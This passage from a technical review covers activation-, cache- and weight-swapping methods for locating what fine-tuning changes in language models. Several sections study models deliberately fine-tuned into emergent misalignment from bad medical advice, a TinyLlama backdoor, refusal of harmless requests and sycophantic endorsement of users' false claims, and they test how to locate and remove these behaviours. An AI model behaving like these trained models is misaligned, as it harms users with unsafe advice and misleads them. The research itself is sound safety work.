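For at least one other behaviour, a full swap works because it supplies the parent's representation of each token in the particular prompt, rather than a shift that is the same for every prompt. Sharma and Trivedi tested this by averaging the parent–child difference over many prompts and adding that fixed vector to the child. The behaviour hardly changed, although a full swap at the same layers reversed it.

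### Reversal is not localization

Sharma and Trivedi warn that a swap at layer 10 can remove a behaviour even if fine-tuning did not put all of it in the first ten layers. Fine-tuning may have taught the lower layers to produce a signal and the upper layers to act on it. Replacing the lower layers then removes the behaviour because the upper layers no longer receive the signal.

To tell these cases apart, researchers also make the opposite swap, putting the child's activations into the parent at the same layer. This tests whether the child's lower layers can install the behaviour in a model whose upper layers never had the fine-tuning. The two swaps have four possible outcomes:

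| Parent's lower layers, child's upper layers | Child's lower layers, parent's upper layers | Where the change is |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour disappears | Behaviour appears | In the lower layers |
| Behaviour disappears | Behaviour does not appear | Split between lower and upper layers, with both needed |
| Behaviour remains | Behaviour appears | In both, with either one enough |
| Behaviour remains | Behaviour does not appear | In the upper layers |

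Only the results in the top and bottom rows show that the change is on one side of the swap, and even these narrow it only to a block of layers. To narrow it to a single layer, the researcher has to show that swapping at one layer gives a different outcome from swapping at the next.

Some behaviours approximately pass this test. For questions that invite common misconceptions, Sharma and Trivedi found that the two directions crossed the halfway point within about three layers of each other. Emergent misalignment does not pass. A swap at layer 10 nearly eliminated it from the 7B medical model, but the opposite swap produced it in the parent only when most of the layers came from the child. The results at layer 10 therefore match the second row of the table, where the early layers are necessary but don't contain the whole mechanism. The TinyLlama backdoor also appeared in the clean model only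 with most of the child's layers. It survived a swap halfway through the network too, so the bottom row fits best at that point.

Laubrock found a similar asymmetry with short chat messages. The Apertus parent scored −0.23 and its child −0.73. Swapping eight of the parent's layers into the child raised the child's score to −0.27. Swapping eight of the child's layers into the parent lowered the parent's score only to −0.31, and it took 16 layers to lower it to −0.70.

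Zhou's experiment measures this dependence between lower and upper layers. Zhou split each model at about 60% of its depth and ran all four combinations of parent and child. The test was the first word or word piece on which the two models disagreed, and the score was the child's choice minus the parent's choice, in logits. Replacing the parent's upper layers with the child's raises this score by some amount, and the question is whether the amount depends on what comes before:

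dependence = effect after the child's lower layers − effect after the parent's lower layers

Across the five instruction-tuned models, the child's upper layers added 2.44 logits after their own lower layers but only 0.76 after the parent's, a dependence of 1.68. By contrast, the upper layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, added 3.28 logits on mathematical prompts after their own lower layers and 3.43 after the parent's. They had learned something substantial that worked about as well on activations from a model without the mathematical training.

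These models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment with two sets of fine-tunes that learned to give identical answers in identical formats. Prompts for one set requested the format in ordinary language, and prompts for the other used an invented code. Learning the codes increased the dependence by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the increase appeared in all six pairs of training runs. Two siblings can therefore learn the same outputs but divide the computation differently between their layers, so toxic siblings with equal toxicity scores may give different results when a researcher swaps their layers.

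### Is alignment localized?

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, makes a strong claim about where preference training acts. Chaudhury compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. For each pair, the score was:

preference score = log-probability of the preferred answer − log-probability of the rejected answer

Chaudhury moved activations from the tuned model into the base model one layer at a time and recorded the change in this score. The score rose most after swaps in the middle layers, while early and late layers had little effect. Chaudhury then used LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, to predict the change in score from the distance between the two models' activations at each of the 16 layers. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localized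 in a bottleneck in the middle of the network.

The regression only weakly supports this. The coefficient at layer 8 is −0.18, so a larger difference between the models at that layer went with a smaller gain. If the change at layer 8 produced the preference, a positive coefficient would be more natural. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar distances, because each adds to the same residual stream. LASSO often keeps one of several similar predictors and drops the rest, so the zero coefficients at the other layers do not show that those layers are unimportant.

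The swaps fail the two-direction test. Chaudhury found that putting the base model's activations into the tuned model produced "minimal change", and interprets this as alignment information flowing in one direction. A behaviour that appears after one swap and remains after the opposite swap belongs in the third row of the table above. Either set of layers is enough to produce that behaviour, which is evidence against a single location.

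The weak effect of late layers is even harder to explain. If the swap covers the whole residual stream at every position, a swap at the last layer turns the base model into the tuned model except for the final output step, so it should reproduce nearly all of the difference between them. One explanation is that the two unaltered models have similar preference scores, and the peak in the middle is an effect of the composite, like the extreme scores that Laubrock found. Another is that the swap replaced only part of the stream. Plotting the unaltered models' scores beside the curve would help to decide between these explanations.

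Two inconsistencies elsewhere in the paper make the finding difficult to interpret. Chaudhury says the tuned model was made by supervised fine-tuning, but a figure labels it as trained with direct preference optimization, a method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Chaudhury also reports that four components of the activations reproduce almost the full effect, but gives their share of the variance as about 15% in the text and 0.986 in a table. A share of 15% would mean that a small part of the activity carries the preference, whereas at 0.986 the four components are nearly the whole activation and would be expected to reproduce most of the effect.

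At most, the experiment shows that activations from the middle of one small tuned model can raise its parent's relative preference for the answers people chose. To justify the title, Chaudhury would need to show that putting the parent's activations into the tuned model at the same depth removes that preference, and that both effects change sharply from one layer to the next.

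## Narrowing the difference to token positions, attention heads and weights

A whole-layer swap can locate a difference only by its depth in the network. To narrow it further, researchers can swap activations at only some token positions, swap the outputs of only a few attention heads, or swap the weights that produce the activations instead of the activations themselves.

### Swapping the key-value cache

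Attention uses three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the model compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, then adds up those tokens' values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match better. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

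In an ordinary transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through the cache. If a researcher gives the target model the source's cache for the prompt, the target generates each new token with its own weights but uses the source's processing of the prompt. This splits the computation between the two models by token position, instead of by depth as in a whole-layer swap.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, used such swaps to find out whether a fine-tuned behaviour arises while a model processes the prompt or while it writes the answer. They took three instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B) and fine-tuned each on 12 tasks with LoRA:

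- Four tasks taught conventions: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only the answer.
- Four taught dispositions. Three used bad medical, financial or sports advice to produce emergent misalignment, and one taught the model to endorse a user's false claims about geography.
- Four taught capabilities: extracting records in JSON (a structured data format), turning requests into a formal notation, and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words phonetically.

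The experiment replaced the target model's key-value cache with the source model's over three spans: every prompt token except the last, the whole prompt, or the whole prompt and the answer as it grew. The target model generated every word of the answer in all three conditions. In the third, the source model only supplied the keys and values for each word after it had been generated. Each condition had 43 to 150 prompts, with 20 answers per prompt.

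As with whole-layer swaps, putting the child's cache into the parent tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and the opposite swap tests whether the child relies on it. Loos and Eberle sort their results into four groups:

| | Child relies on its cache | Child does not rely on its cache |
|---|---|---|
| Child's cache is sufficient | German, lower case, refusal, misalignment, false claims; step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
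| Child's cache is not sufficient | Misalignment in the Qwen models, if the swap omits the last prompt token | JSON extraction, formal notation, both transcription tasks |

Most conventions and dispositions are in the top left, and the capabilities are in the bottom right. The medical fine-tune of Qwen2.5 illustrates what "sufficient" means here. The parent gave misaligned answers 0% of the time and the child 7.2%. With the child's cache for both prompt and answer, the parent's rate rose to 4.8%, even though nobody had trained its weights on bad advice. These rates are too low to say exactly how much of the behaviour the cache carries, but the parent never produced it without the cache.

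Some of the other entries are less clear-cut. The lower-case habit in Qwen2.5 reached only about 48% in the parent. Llama already reasoned step by step fairly often before fine-tuning, so its place in the top right is weak evidence of what fine-tuning did. In the formal notation task, giving the child the parent's cache for both prompt and answer made 17% to 41% of answers collapse into repetition, so part of that drop comes from damage to the child's output.

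Loos and Eberle suggest that this kind of fine-tuning acts like a learned steering signal in the prompt's cached states, activating behaviour the parent can already produce. This fits the results well, since a plain instruction can also make the parent follow any of the four conventions. A cache may still be able to carry a new capability, as other researchers have trained caches specifically for reasoning tasks and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning.

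### A few tokens carry most of the effect

Adding the last prompt token to the swap made a large difference for the dispositions. Loos and Eberle therefore extended the swapped cache one token at a time and measured whether the target's predictions were closer to the parent's or the child's:

proximity to child = distance from parent / (distance from parent + distance from child)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The score is 0 when the target's predictions are identical to the parent's and 1 when they are identical to the child's.

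In Qwen2.5, the score for several behaviours rose quickly during the system prompt, the fixed text that tells the model it is Qwen, a helpful assistant. The user's question hardly changed the score, but the chat-template tokens between the question and the answer raised it further, by a large amount for the dispositions. In Qwen3.5, which had no system prompt in these tests, the score for conventions and dispositions was still between 0.02 and 0.17 when the parent had the child's cache up to the end of the user's question. Nearly all of the shift came in the last few template tokens.

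These tokens are identical in every training example, which probably explains why fine-tuning puts its changes there. The score also changes when the target drifts away from both models, and it measures predictions along a given text rather than freely written answers. Despite these limits, the curves mostly agree with the behavioural results.

If toxicity behaves like the dispositions in this study, much of the change from fine-tuning may be in the template tokens. Comparing toxic models on paired prompts by swapping activations only at the words that differ, such as "worthless idiot", would then miss that change.

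### The training recipe changes the answer

A child's behavior depends less on its own cache when the developer trains it more strongly. Loos and Eberle tested this mainly with the German habit in Qwen2.5, replacing the child's cache with the parent's at every prompt token except the last. With LoRA at their usual learning rate of 0.00001, the child stopped answering in German after the swap. It still answered in German 64% of the time at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 86% of the time at 0.0002. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, gave results like those of LoRA at a learning rate about eight times higher.

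The opposite swap was more stable. With the child's cache, the parent answered in German 78% to 97% of the time at every LoRA learning rate in this test. After full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00003, it did so only 21% of the time, although the child itself nearly always answered in German. A behaviour can therefore move from the top left of the table to the top right, and then towards the bottom right, without any visible change in the child.

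The location of misalignment also changed. In fully fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama, 5% to 8% of answers were misaligned. Giving the parent the child's prompt cache produced at most 1% misaligned answers, and giving the child the parent's cache reduced its rate to at most 2%. This fits the bottom-left group in the table, where the behaviour needs both the cache and the fine-tuned weights. Each group describes a behaviour together with a training recipe, so researchers should test siblings trained with the same recipe.

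### What a model represents and how it uses it

Swapping activations by position can also show whether fine-tuning changed what a model represents about a text or how it uses that information to answer. Laubrock's task of judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text suits this purpose because the text comes before the question, so the activations at its words cannot depend on the question.

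Laubrock first trained probes on six base models and their post-trained versions. At two thirds of the models' depth, the probes' median sensitivity was 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper passages and 3.70 for textbook summaries, out of a maximum of 3.73. The models' own answers were much less sensitive, and many were at or below chance, so the models did not make good use of information that was available in both versions. Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by a further 0.34 on average. A probe fitted to one version's activations at the words of the text worked almost as well on the other version. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, probes transferred between versions lost 0.7 to 1.9 points in the upper layers.

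The developers of OLMo 2 and Apertus published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so Laubrock could see when the answers changed. On textbook summaries, OLMo 2's sensitivity fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. In later stages, it stayed between −0.44 and −0.46. Apertus also lost its sensitivity during supervised fine-tuning and did not regain it. This was the usual pattern, but one version of OLMo 3 got worse on chat messages only during preference training.

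To see where in the prompt this change was, Laubrock swapped activations between the base and supervised checkpoints at selected positions. These are the results for Apertus at layer 16 of 32:

| Positions swapped | Child with parent's activations | Parent with child's activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0.43 |
| The text | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| The question and answer cue after it | 0.41 | −0.42 |

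Swapping the activations on the text made almost no difference, but swapping those after it transferred the whole change in both directions. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. The −0.42 is well below the child's own score, so here again a composite behaved more extremely than either original.

A swap at layer 16 can miss changes to the text's representation, because information from the text has already passed to later tokens in the layers below. Laubrock therefore repeated the swaps at 12 different layers. In OLMo 2, the text's activations carried none of the change at any of these layers. In Apertus, they carried roughly a quarter to a half of it in the lower layers and none from layer 14 onwards, so the text's representation did change in that model.

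A second task gave an even clearer case of changed representation. Laubrock asked models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes decoded the truth perfectly from all six base models, but the Apertus base model's answers had a sensitivity of −0.88 and OLMo 2's only 0.80. Supervised fine-tuning raised sensitivity to 4.54, the maximum, in Apertus and to 3.36 in OLMo 2. In OLMo 2, moving only the child's activations for the statement's words into the parent at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, whatever the task. In Apertus, the same swap produced at most 23% of the improvement, and most of it came from the positions after the statement.

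Laubrock also showed that training data can determine how a model uses what it represents. After the OLMo 2 base model was fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news texts, its sensitivity on newspaper passages was 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random. On chat messages, training with correct labels made the answers worse (−0.58 compared with −0.21), because the signs of AI writing in news are misleading in chats. Probe results at the words of the texts hardly changed.

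Toxic and non-toxic sibling models could differ in the same way. Both might represent a comment as abusive, but one might continue the abuse while the other objects to it. Swapping activations between them at the words of the comment would then work well, and a researcher who tested only those positions would wrongly conclude that the models share a mechanism for toxic behaviour.

### Searching for attention heads

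Researchers had already used swaps between models to study individual heads. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked why training on arithmetic made Llama-7B better at entity tracking, or remembering which object is where. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and ends with "Box F contains the", so the correct next word is "apple".

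They found 72 attention heads in the original model that do this task together. Some heads find the position of the right object in the list, others pass that position to the end of the prompt, and a last group uses it to fetch the object's name. To test the set, they replaced the output of every other head with its average and measured accuracy. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions:

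| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same size scored about 0% to 1%. The original heads therefore still accounted for most of the models' performance after fine-tuning, although the two arithmetic models also used additional heads. A new search in those two models found about 175 heads, which included most of the original 72 and performed the same functions.

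Prakash and colleagues then copied the output of one group of heads at a time from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Copying the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models. They conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism instead of building a new one, but note that they studied only one task and three fine-tunes. They also copied outputs only from the arithmetic models into Llama, so the experiment does not show that the arithmetic models depend on these improved outputs. Because the fetching heads are the last step, their output already includes any improvement from earlier steps.

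In an exploratory experiment posted online in 2026, a researcher applied a similar swap to a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The search covered all 784 attention heads and 224 slices of the multilayer perceptrons, for a total of 1,008 units.

1. The researcher ranked the units by how much fine-tuning had changed their weights and kept 200.
2. Each unit's activations went from the clean parent into the child on their own. The researcher kept the units that clearly moved multiple-choice answers towards the safe option.
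3. The researcher then combined units one at a time, keeping each new one only if safety improved and performance on science questions did not fall too far.

The search stopped at 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. A language model that didn't know which version had written each answer then judged the answers to 36 held-out medical questions:

| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
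| Clean parent | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned child | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Child with 17 heads from the parent | 27 | 8 | 1 |

The author describes these numbers as worked examples rather than measurements, since they come from one random seed and from LoRA fine-tunes only. The search was also sensitive to its settings. On Llama-3.1-8B, only 3 of 30 answers were safe until the author loosened the limit on science performance, which raised the count to 19. The author relied on written answers because the multiple-choice scores were unreliable. The 17 heads raised the medical score by 8.0 logits, against 1.5 for 17 random units, but they also raised the unrelated science score by 4.3.

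The post says that the swap does not work in reverse, but its evidence does not show this. Its test added a single direction to the clean model, which had little effect, but did not copy the bad model's 17 heads into it. The experiment shows that the child's bad advice depends on the output of these heads, but not that this output is enough to cause bad advice. A search that adds one unit at a time also finds only one set that works, and there may be others.

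The units that mattered most in the swaps differed from those that fine-tuning had changed most. According to the author, the training added weights only to the multilayer perceptrons, but the search selected only attention heads. If so, these heads have the same weights in both models, and their outputs differ only because their inputs do.

### Where a behaviour is written

Researchers can swap weights instead of activations to separate the components that fine-tuning changed from those that only pass the change along. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the parent and child the same prompt and copied only the weights of one head or one perceptron neuron from the child into the parent.

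Suppose fine-tuning alters a neuron in layer 3 so that it responds to an instruction to write in capitals, and an unaltered head in layer 15 passes this signal on. Copying the head's activation from the child into the parent transfers the signal. Copying the head's weights has no effect, because they are the same in both models, but copying the neuron's weights makes the parent's neuron produce the signal.

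Sun and colleagues applied this to six formatting instructions, such as writing entirely in capitals or without commas. For each one they averaged the difference between the child's activations with and without the instruction, which gave a direction in activation space. The score for a model was how closely its activation at a chosen layer pointed in that direction:

recovery = (patched parent's score − parent's score) / (child's score − parent's score)

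A recovery of 1 means that swapping the component closes the whole gap between parent and child, and 0 means the swap has no effect. Activation swaps were scored with the same formula, so the two methods are directly comparable.

For the capitals instruction in Llama-3.2-3B, activation swaps pointed mainly to heads in the middle layers, and weight swaps pointed mainly to neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of those heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them alone in the parent recovered little of it. The early neurons passed both tests. Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons supply the important heads. On average across the six instructions, their overlap with the neurons found by weight swaps was about 54% for the best-matching head and 35% across the top 20 heads. This overlap supports the idea that the early neurons start the signal and the heads pass it on, but it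 leaves much of the heads' input unexplained.

The method may underestimate attention heads, because Sun and colleagues replaced a head's query and output weights but not its key and value weights. Swapping one component at a time can also miss components that work only together. In their tests, disabling a small group of early neurons made the behaviour collapse, although no single neuron accounted for it. They also left out most of the benchmark's formatting instructions, because they could not extract a reliable direction for them. Applying the method to toxicity would also require such a direction, or a score based directly on the output.

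Computing time is another obstacle. Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for a 13B model. Estimating each effect from gradients took 6 and 28 seconds, but found only 80% and 49% of the top 1,000 neurons identified by exact testing. The estimates are useful for choosing candidates, which the researcher then has to test exactly.

### What each level can establish

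| What the researcher swaps | What success can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Cache or activations at chosen tokens | Where in the prompt the difference is, at that depth | Whether it arose there or came from earlier tokens |
| Outputs of chosen heads | That the difference passes through these heads | Whether their own weights changed, and whether other heads would do as well |
| Weights of chosen components | That these trained changes can restart the behaviour in the parent | Whether the child needs them, and which components work only in combination |

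Cache swaps are a sensible first step because they need no search, and their results show which positions to include in later tests. Weight swaps are worth the effort mainly when someone wants to repair a model or find out what training changed in it.

Finding the same location in two sibling models is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. Nearly any fine-tune might use the last template token, since every training example contains it, and two models can store different information there. The researcher still has to exchange the activations at that location between the siblings and check that each model then behaves as predicted.

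## Learning a map between two models' activations

Direct swaps work between a parent model and its fine-tuned child because the two usually store information along nearly the same directions. When two models store the same information along different directions, a direct swap puts it along directions the receiving model doesn't use for it, so researchers have to learn a map between the two sets of activations.

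The need for a map is clearest between models that never shared weights. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares separately trained language models for different languages and tests whether an activation from one model can be matched to its counterpart in the other. With a rotation between the models, the top match was correct 98.1% of the time for English and French at layer 8. Matching was far more accurate with the rotation than with unmapped activations at every layer. Models from the same family can also need a map. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, fits a linear map before transferring a direction from a smaller model to a larger one, because the two have different activation coordinates.

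A rotation is a restrictive map because it turns the axes without stretching them. This restriction doesn't seem to make it perform much worse. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares rotations with ridge regression, which can also stretch and shear, on 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. It uses coordinates that reflect how activations affect the output. In the late layers, the rotation did at least as well as ridge regression in 49 of the 56 pairs.

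These studies fit their maps so that activations from one model resemble those of the other. The receiving model may still be unable to use the mapped activations, as happened with one linear map described in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026). Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) and Model Alignment Search (MAS) instead adjust the map until the model behaves as predicted after a swap.

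### Rotate, exchange, rotate back

DAS works within a single model. The two-neuron network for "p and q" described earlier answers "true" when its neurons add up to more than 1.8:

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p false, q true | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Both true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

With the first row as the target and the second as the source, copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. This is still below 1.8, so the answer wrongly stays false.

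The network's weights rotate its inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the activations back by 20 degrees separates p from q. In the new coordinates, the first is p and the second is q, so the target is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the target's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Converting this back to neuron activations gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true".

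The same three steps work for vectors of any length. Let h be an activation and Q a rotation matrix:

1. Rotate both activations: z = Qh.
2. Keep the target's values in most dimensions of z, and take the source's values in the chosen ones.
3. Rotate the result back with Q⁻¹.

In one line:

new h = Q⁻¹ [(I − D) Q h_target + D Q h_source]

D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each dimension the researcher exchanges and a 0 for every other dimension, and I is the identity matrix. The exchanged dimensions form the aligned subspace. Because a rotation loses no information, swapping an activation with itself leaves it unchanged.

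We can work out the rotation by hand in the two-neuron network, but in a larger network DAS learns it from examples. Each example has a target input, a source input and the output that the causal diagram predicts after the swap. The researcher starts with an arbitrary rotation, performs the swap and measures how much probability the network assigns to the predicted output. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to raise that probability. The network's weights stay frozen, so only the choice of axes changes.

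The researcher also has to decide how many dimensions to exchange. Geiger and colleagues tried several sizes on a network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They looked for two intermediate variables, each representing whether one of the pairs matches. In a layer of 16 neurons, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0.88 with the smallest number of dimensions they tried, 0.97 with the next and 1.00 with the largest. Searching over groups of neurons without any rotation reached at most 0.60. These are the best of three runs, scored on the training data, so they show that a good rotation exists but don't measure how well DAS would do on new inputs.

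### One rotation per model

MAS extends this to two or more models. Each model gets its own rotation, and all the rotations lead into the same aligned subspace. If the target is model i and the source is model j, the swap is:

new hᵢ = Qᵢ⁻¹ [(I − Dᵢ) Qᵢ hᵢ + Dⱼ Qⱼ hⱼ]

The formula is the same as in DAS, except that the last term uses the source model's own rotation. Grant also multiplies each rotation by a learned number, in case one model's activations are larger overall than the other's. The two models' activation vectors can have different numbers of dimensions, as long as the number of exchanged dimensions is the same.

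Suppose two models are both counting something, and each model's activation is a pair of numbers. Model A's rotation has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Model B's rotation is the identity, so its activations are already in the shared coordinates. The first shared coordinate is the count.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | (1, 3) | (5, 2) |
| After rotation | (3, 1) | (5, 2) |
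| After exchanging the first dimension | (5, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Rotated back | (2.2, 4.6) | (3, 2) |

The first row of model A's rotation gives its count, 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. After the exchange, A has B's count of 5 and B has A's count of 3, and each keeps its own second coordinate. Multiplying by the inverse rotation returns A to its raw form, with values 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 2.2 and 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6.

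Copying A's first raw number, 1, directly into B would have given B a count of 1, although A's count was 3. Copying B's 5 directly into A would have made A's raw activation (5, 3), which is (5.4, −2.2) in the shared coordinates. The count would have been 5.4 instead of 5, and the second coordinate would have changed to −2.2 when it should have stayed at 1.

### Training on all four swaps

Two models allow four orderings of source and target: A into A, A into B, B into A and B into B. MAS trains on all of them. For a single swap, the loss is the average surprise of the target model at the tokens it ought to produce:

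loss = −(1/S) × Σ log p(predicted token s)

S is the number of predicted tokens, and p is the probability that the target model gives to each one after the swap. The total loss adds up the average loss for every ordering:

total loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ (average loss for swaps from model j into model i)

Gradient descent adjusts both rotations together to lower this total. The loss rises if a rotation works well as a source but badly as a target, or if it works only with the other model.

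After training, Grant runs new swaps and counts a trial as correct only if the target produces every predictable token correctly. The reported IIA is the lowest of the four orderings' scores. If the orderings score 0.95, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.60, the reported IIA is 0.60, not the average of 0.85. This is cautious, because a high score in one direction can't make up for a low score in another, but researchers should publish all four scores so that readers can see which ordering did badly. If the 0.60 is for A into A, the method has not isolated the relevant information even within A, and the score is little evidence of how A compares with B. If both within-model swaps score well and a cross-model swap scores badly, the models probably differ, or the training found no good common subspace.

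### Why a one-way map can mislead

Model stitching is an older way to connect two networks. A researcher trains a linear map that takes activations from the source and feeds them into the target's upper layers, then checks whether the combined network does the task. MAS includes this as a special case. If the researcher exchanges every dimension, nothing of the target's activation remains and the formula becomes:

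new hᵢ = Qᵢ⁻¹ Qⱼ hⱼ

This is a stitch whose map is a rotation. If the two rotations are also equal, they cancel out and leave a direct swap.

The important difference is that researchers normally train a stitch in only one direction. The two hand-built networks that add three numbers show what can go wrong. Call the one that ignores its first hidden unit the ignoring network and the other the using network. With the same inputs as before, exchanging that unit should change the answer from 6 to 12:

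| Source | Target | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring network | Using network | 12 |
| Using network | Using network | 12 |
| Using network | Ignoring network | 6 |
| Ignoring network | Ignoring network | 6 |

The last two rows show that the two networks work differently, though a stitch trained only on the first row would score perfectly and suggest that they work the same way. The within-model swap in the last row is especially useful because it shows, without involving a second model, that the ignoring network does not use its own first unit.

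That unit lies in the network's behavioural null space. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define this space precisely. If f is the rest of the network's computation and X is a set of activations, a change v is in the null space when

f(x + v) = f(x) for every x in X.

A stitch can read information from the source model's null space, which the source doesn't use, and write it to directions that the target model uses. The null space is defined relative to a set of inputs X, so a direction that has no effect on the model's output for one set of inputs may have an effect for another.

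Grant may have found a real case in gated recurrent units (GRUs), small networks that read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single state vector as their memory. Some of these networks learned a counting task in which the tokens to count and the tokens to produce were identical. A one-way linear map transferred the count between two of them, but MAS did not. Grant suggests that the one-way map discarded conflicting activity that a within-model swap would have left in place, but did not prove this.

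The number of dimensions each method needs supports the same conclusion. In Grant's test on small recurrent networks, stitching was nearly perfect with a rank-2 map, which passes only two dimensions of the source's activity, while DAS and MAS needed about four. A likely reason is that a stitch replaces the target's whole state, so it only has to supply enough information for the correct output. DAS and MAS replace only part of the state, so that part has to include every direction in which old information could still affect the output. The networks therefore probably use more than those two dimensions for their own counting.

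MAS is stricter than stitching, but Grant acknowledges that the aligned subspace can still contain extraneous activity. Grant keeps the subspace small to limit this.

### Counting the maps

A stitching map from model A to model B does not give a map from B to A, so comparing n models by stitching requires a separate map for each ordered pair, or n(n − 1) maps. MAS requires one rotation per model, so comparing six models takes 6 rotations instead of 30 stitching maps.

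The saving applies only if all six models are trained together in one shared subspace. Grant compared only two models at a time, and training two rotations for each of the 15 pairs brings the total back to 30. Joint training also does not reduce the number of ordered pairs to test, which is 36 including within-model swaps.

Pairwise training also allows A and B to share one subspace while B and C share another, whereas joint training requires a single subspace in each model that works with all the other models. A good joint score is therefore stronger evidence that the whole group has something in common. A bad one is harder to interpret, because one unusual model can cause it. With three toxic and three non-toxic siblings, it would make sense to start with pairs and then train each group jointly.

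### Everything relevant, or one named variable

The predicted output determines what the rotations learn to exchange. If it is what the source model would have written next, the rotations must transfer everything that affects the source model's behaviour. If the prediction comes from changing a single variable in a causal diagram, they must transfer that variable and leave the rest of the target's state unchanged.

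Grant compared these options using number tasks, which small networks can learn almost perfectly. The network reads between 1 and 20 tokens and then a trigger. It has to respond with the right number of response tokens, followed by an end token. The right number depends on the task. Suppose the source has counted five tokens and the target has counted two, and the trigger comes next:

| Target's task | Responses without a swap | Responses after receiving the source's count |
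|---|---|---|
| Counting: repeat the number | 2 | 5 |
| Modulo: give the remainder after dividing by 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Rounding: round to the nearest multiple of 3 | 3 | 6 |

Transferring the source's entire behaviour only makes sense if both models do the same task. A counting network, for example, would respond five times, which a rounding network's task never requires. Transferring only the count allows a comparison across tasks, because each target applies its own rule to the number it receives.

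Grant found that counts could be transferred between GRUs trained on the counting task, but that GRUs trained on different tasks represent number differently. This may be partly because some networks don't keep the full count. A modulo network responds the same way to five tokens as to one, so it can do its task by keeping only the remainder. If it does, no map could recover a count of five from its activations. Researchers should check that both models need a variable before reporting that they fail to share it.

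Grant also compared the counting GRUs with GRUs trained on chains of additions and subtractions. These arithmetic networks must track two numbers, the running total and how many operations remain. The count from the counting networks exchanged well with the number of remaining operations, but less well with the running total. The running total covers a wider range of values, so Grant also tried restricting it to between 1 and 10, the same range as the remaining operations. Its score rose considerably but stayed below the score for the remaining operations. Grant takes this as a sign that the networks represent a number that goes up or down by one differently from a number they do arithmetic on. The evidence comes from tiny networks and few training runs, but it shows that exchanging a named variable can separate two quantities that an exchange of all relevant information could not.

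A high IIA for a variable does not prove that the model computes that variable. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. They then learned a second rotation inside that subspace, which separated it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The model had stored the two words separately, and later layers could compute the relation from them. In the task with pairs of objects, the same check failed to separate the variable into the identities of the objects, so that network did represent whether the objects matched.

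Toxicity has no obvious named variable. A researcher could define one as "the input contains abuse" and set its value with paired prompts, but the diagram would also have to predict what each model writes in response. Grant avoided this problem in the language-model experiment by transferring everything relevant, so the resulting score covers grammar, topic and style as well as toxicity.

### Swapping at many positions

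A recurrent network stores all its information about earlier tokens in the current state vector, so one swap at one position can change its whole memory. A transformer can also attend to earlier positions. If a researcher swaps the count only at the latest token, later layers can still recompute the count from the original tokens.

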